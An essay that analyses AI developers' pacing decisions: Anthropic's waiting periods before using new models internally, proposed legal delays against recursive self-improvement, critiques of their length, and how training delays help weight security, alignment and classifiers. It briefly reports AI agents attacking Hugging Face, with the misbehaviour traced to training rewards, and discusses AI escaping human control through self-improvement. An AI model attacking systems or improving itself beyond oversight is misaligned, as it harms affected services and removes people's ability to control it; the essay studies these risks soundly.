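Anthropic also restricted its own use of finished models. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security staff can use the better model two weeks before capability researchers can. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

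The wait is longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in February, but it restricts fewer uses. It may also be hard to apply because some work, such as writing code that makes a computing cluster run faster, helps both safety and capability research.

A 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because an older model can do some of the same work. If the new model would make research $k$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days costs

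$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days of progress. If the new model doubles the speed, the wait costs 7 days. If it makes research only 25 percent faster, the wait costs just under 3. But the company still gets the full 14 days to test the model before it can affect its successor.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before any company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He doesn't object to routine uses, such as writing code to filter training data, and hopes a waiting period can separate them from full recursive self-improvement.

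The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations to get beyond human control. If nothing advances during the waits, six waits of 14 days postpone that outcome by 84 days. He considers both assumptions optimistic. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. If each new model doubles the speed of research and work continues with the old one during the waits, these delays halve to 42 days and 180 to 270 days.

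Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do so too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. The formula partly supports his objection. If a new model makes research between 1.25 and 2 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets Anthropic back by 18 to 45 days of progress. The company has just accepted a six-week delay on its own, so it could perhaps accept this for one model. But it would lose time again with every new generation, and would lose more each time if each model speeds up research more than the last.

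### What the extra time is good for

Postponing a model also postpones any safety work that needs it, such as red-teaming and fitting classifiers. Tests of an older model may miss what the next one can do. For example, nobody could have measured Mythos Preview's large improvement at attacking Firefox without first training the model.

The engineering argument for delaying a model's release is also an argument against delaying its training. It suggests that a company should train the model and study it without releasing it to customers.

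OpenAI's partial solution is to train on a smaller scale. While its largest run was on hold, it used smaller runs to study how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This works well if problems in a large run also appear in small ones, but not if a large run suddenly produces a new ability, which is when a company most needs a warning.

Amodei answers a broader form of the objection in his September essay. He writes that a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

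The events of 2026 support him on this point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave researchers a detailed record of real misbehaviour, and OpenAI could trace that misbehaviour to rewards it had used in training. Engineers can change such rewards before the next run. Current models can also do some of the work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that the company's models found a large share of them.

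A training delay helps some safeguards more than others. Work on weight security doesn't require the new model, so a delay helps a lot there. It helps less with alignment, because researchers can learn from today's models but can't check that a method works on the next one until they have trained it. Misuse classifiers benefit least. Anthropic's decisions in November fit this pattern. It delayed pretraining to work on weight security and alignment, and delayed release to work on classifiers.

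Amodei also has in mind more time than Anthropic has given itself. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies used it to advance alignment. Almost nine six-week delays would add up to one year.

### How long is enough, and who decides

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That comparison is a fair way to judge how far the delay sets Anthropic back, but it gives little indication of whether the safeguards will be ready. Even a well-prepared switch to SL5 could take six months. A critic can reasonably conclude that six weeks is too short for any improvements that weren't already well advanced.

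Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the six weeks is a real delay, because only insiders have seen the original plan. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to later training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young, another commenter, replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. That possibility gives outsiders some protection against being misled.

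Embedded evaluators could check when the company had meant to start the run and what its staff did with the extra weeks. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and METR's team already has access at Anthropic.

Anthropic will still decide by itself when to resume. Constantin reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has published no measurable standard for being satisfied. More time would not reassure critics who think the company's standard is too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practices Anthropic is striving for "woefully inadequate". On that view, the company could meet its own standard in January and still be wrong to start the run.

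Amodei's proposed law would take part of this decision away from companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. According to Parekh, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block internal training as well as releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that the law would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

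At a United Nations briefing in November, Altman said developers should defer training unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Someone would have to judge that case before the model existed, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, earlier models and the security of the company's systems. A regulator could inspect the security directly but would have to rely on a forecast of the model's behaviour.

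### Delay as a way to get a head start

Suppose a company needs 3 months to secure its weights, 3 months to train a model and 2 months to fit classifiers to the finished model. The figures are invented, and month 0 is when the company first planned to start training.

| Plan | Training | Security ready | Weights without adequate security | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training and security work together | Months 0 to 3 | Month 3 | Up to 3 months | Month 5 |
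| Postpone training until security is ready | Months 3 to 6 | Month 3 | None | Month 8 |
| Start security work 3 months earlier | Months 0 to 3 | Month 0 | None | Month 5 |

Postponing training to catch up on security work protects the weights just as well as starting that work early, but the company releases the model 3 months later. Delaying only the release would not protect the weights during training.

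The delay protects the weights only if the company uses it to improve security. If engineers postpone training by 3 months but start on security only when training begins, the weights are exposed for just as long as in the first plan. Anthropic's transfer of staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, is therefore about as important as the six-week delay.

Delaying training also can't always give a company enough time to build its safeguards. The target for SL5 is 2028 at the earliest, so a developer that postponed its next model until then would wait more than a year while rivals kept training. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable. A company that agrees with him has to build the safeguards that take longest while it continues to train models.
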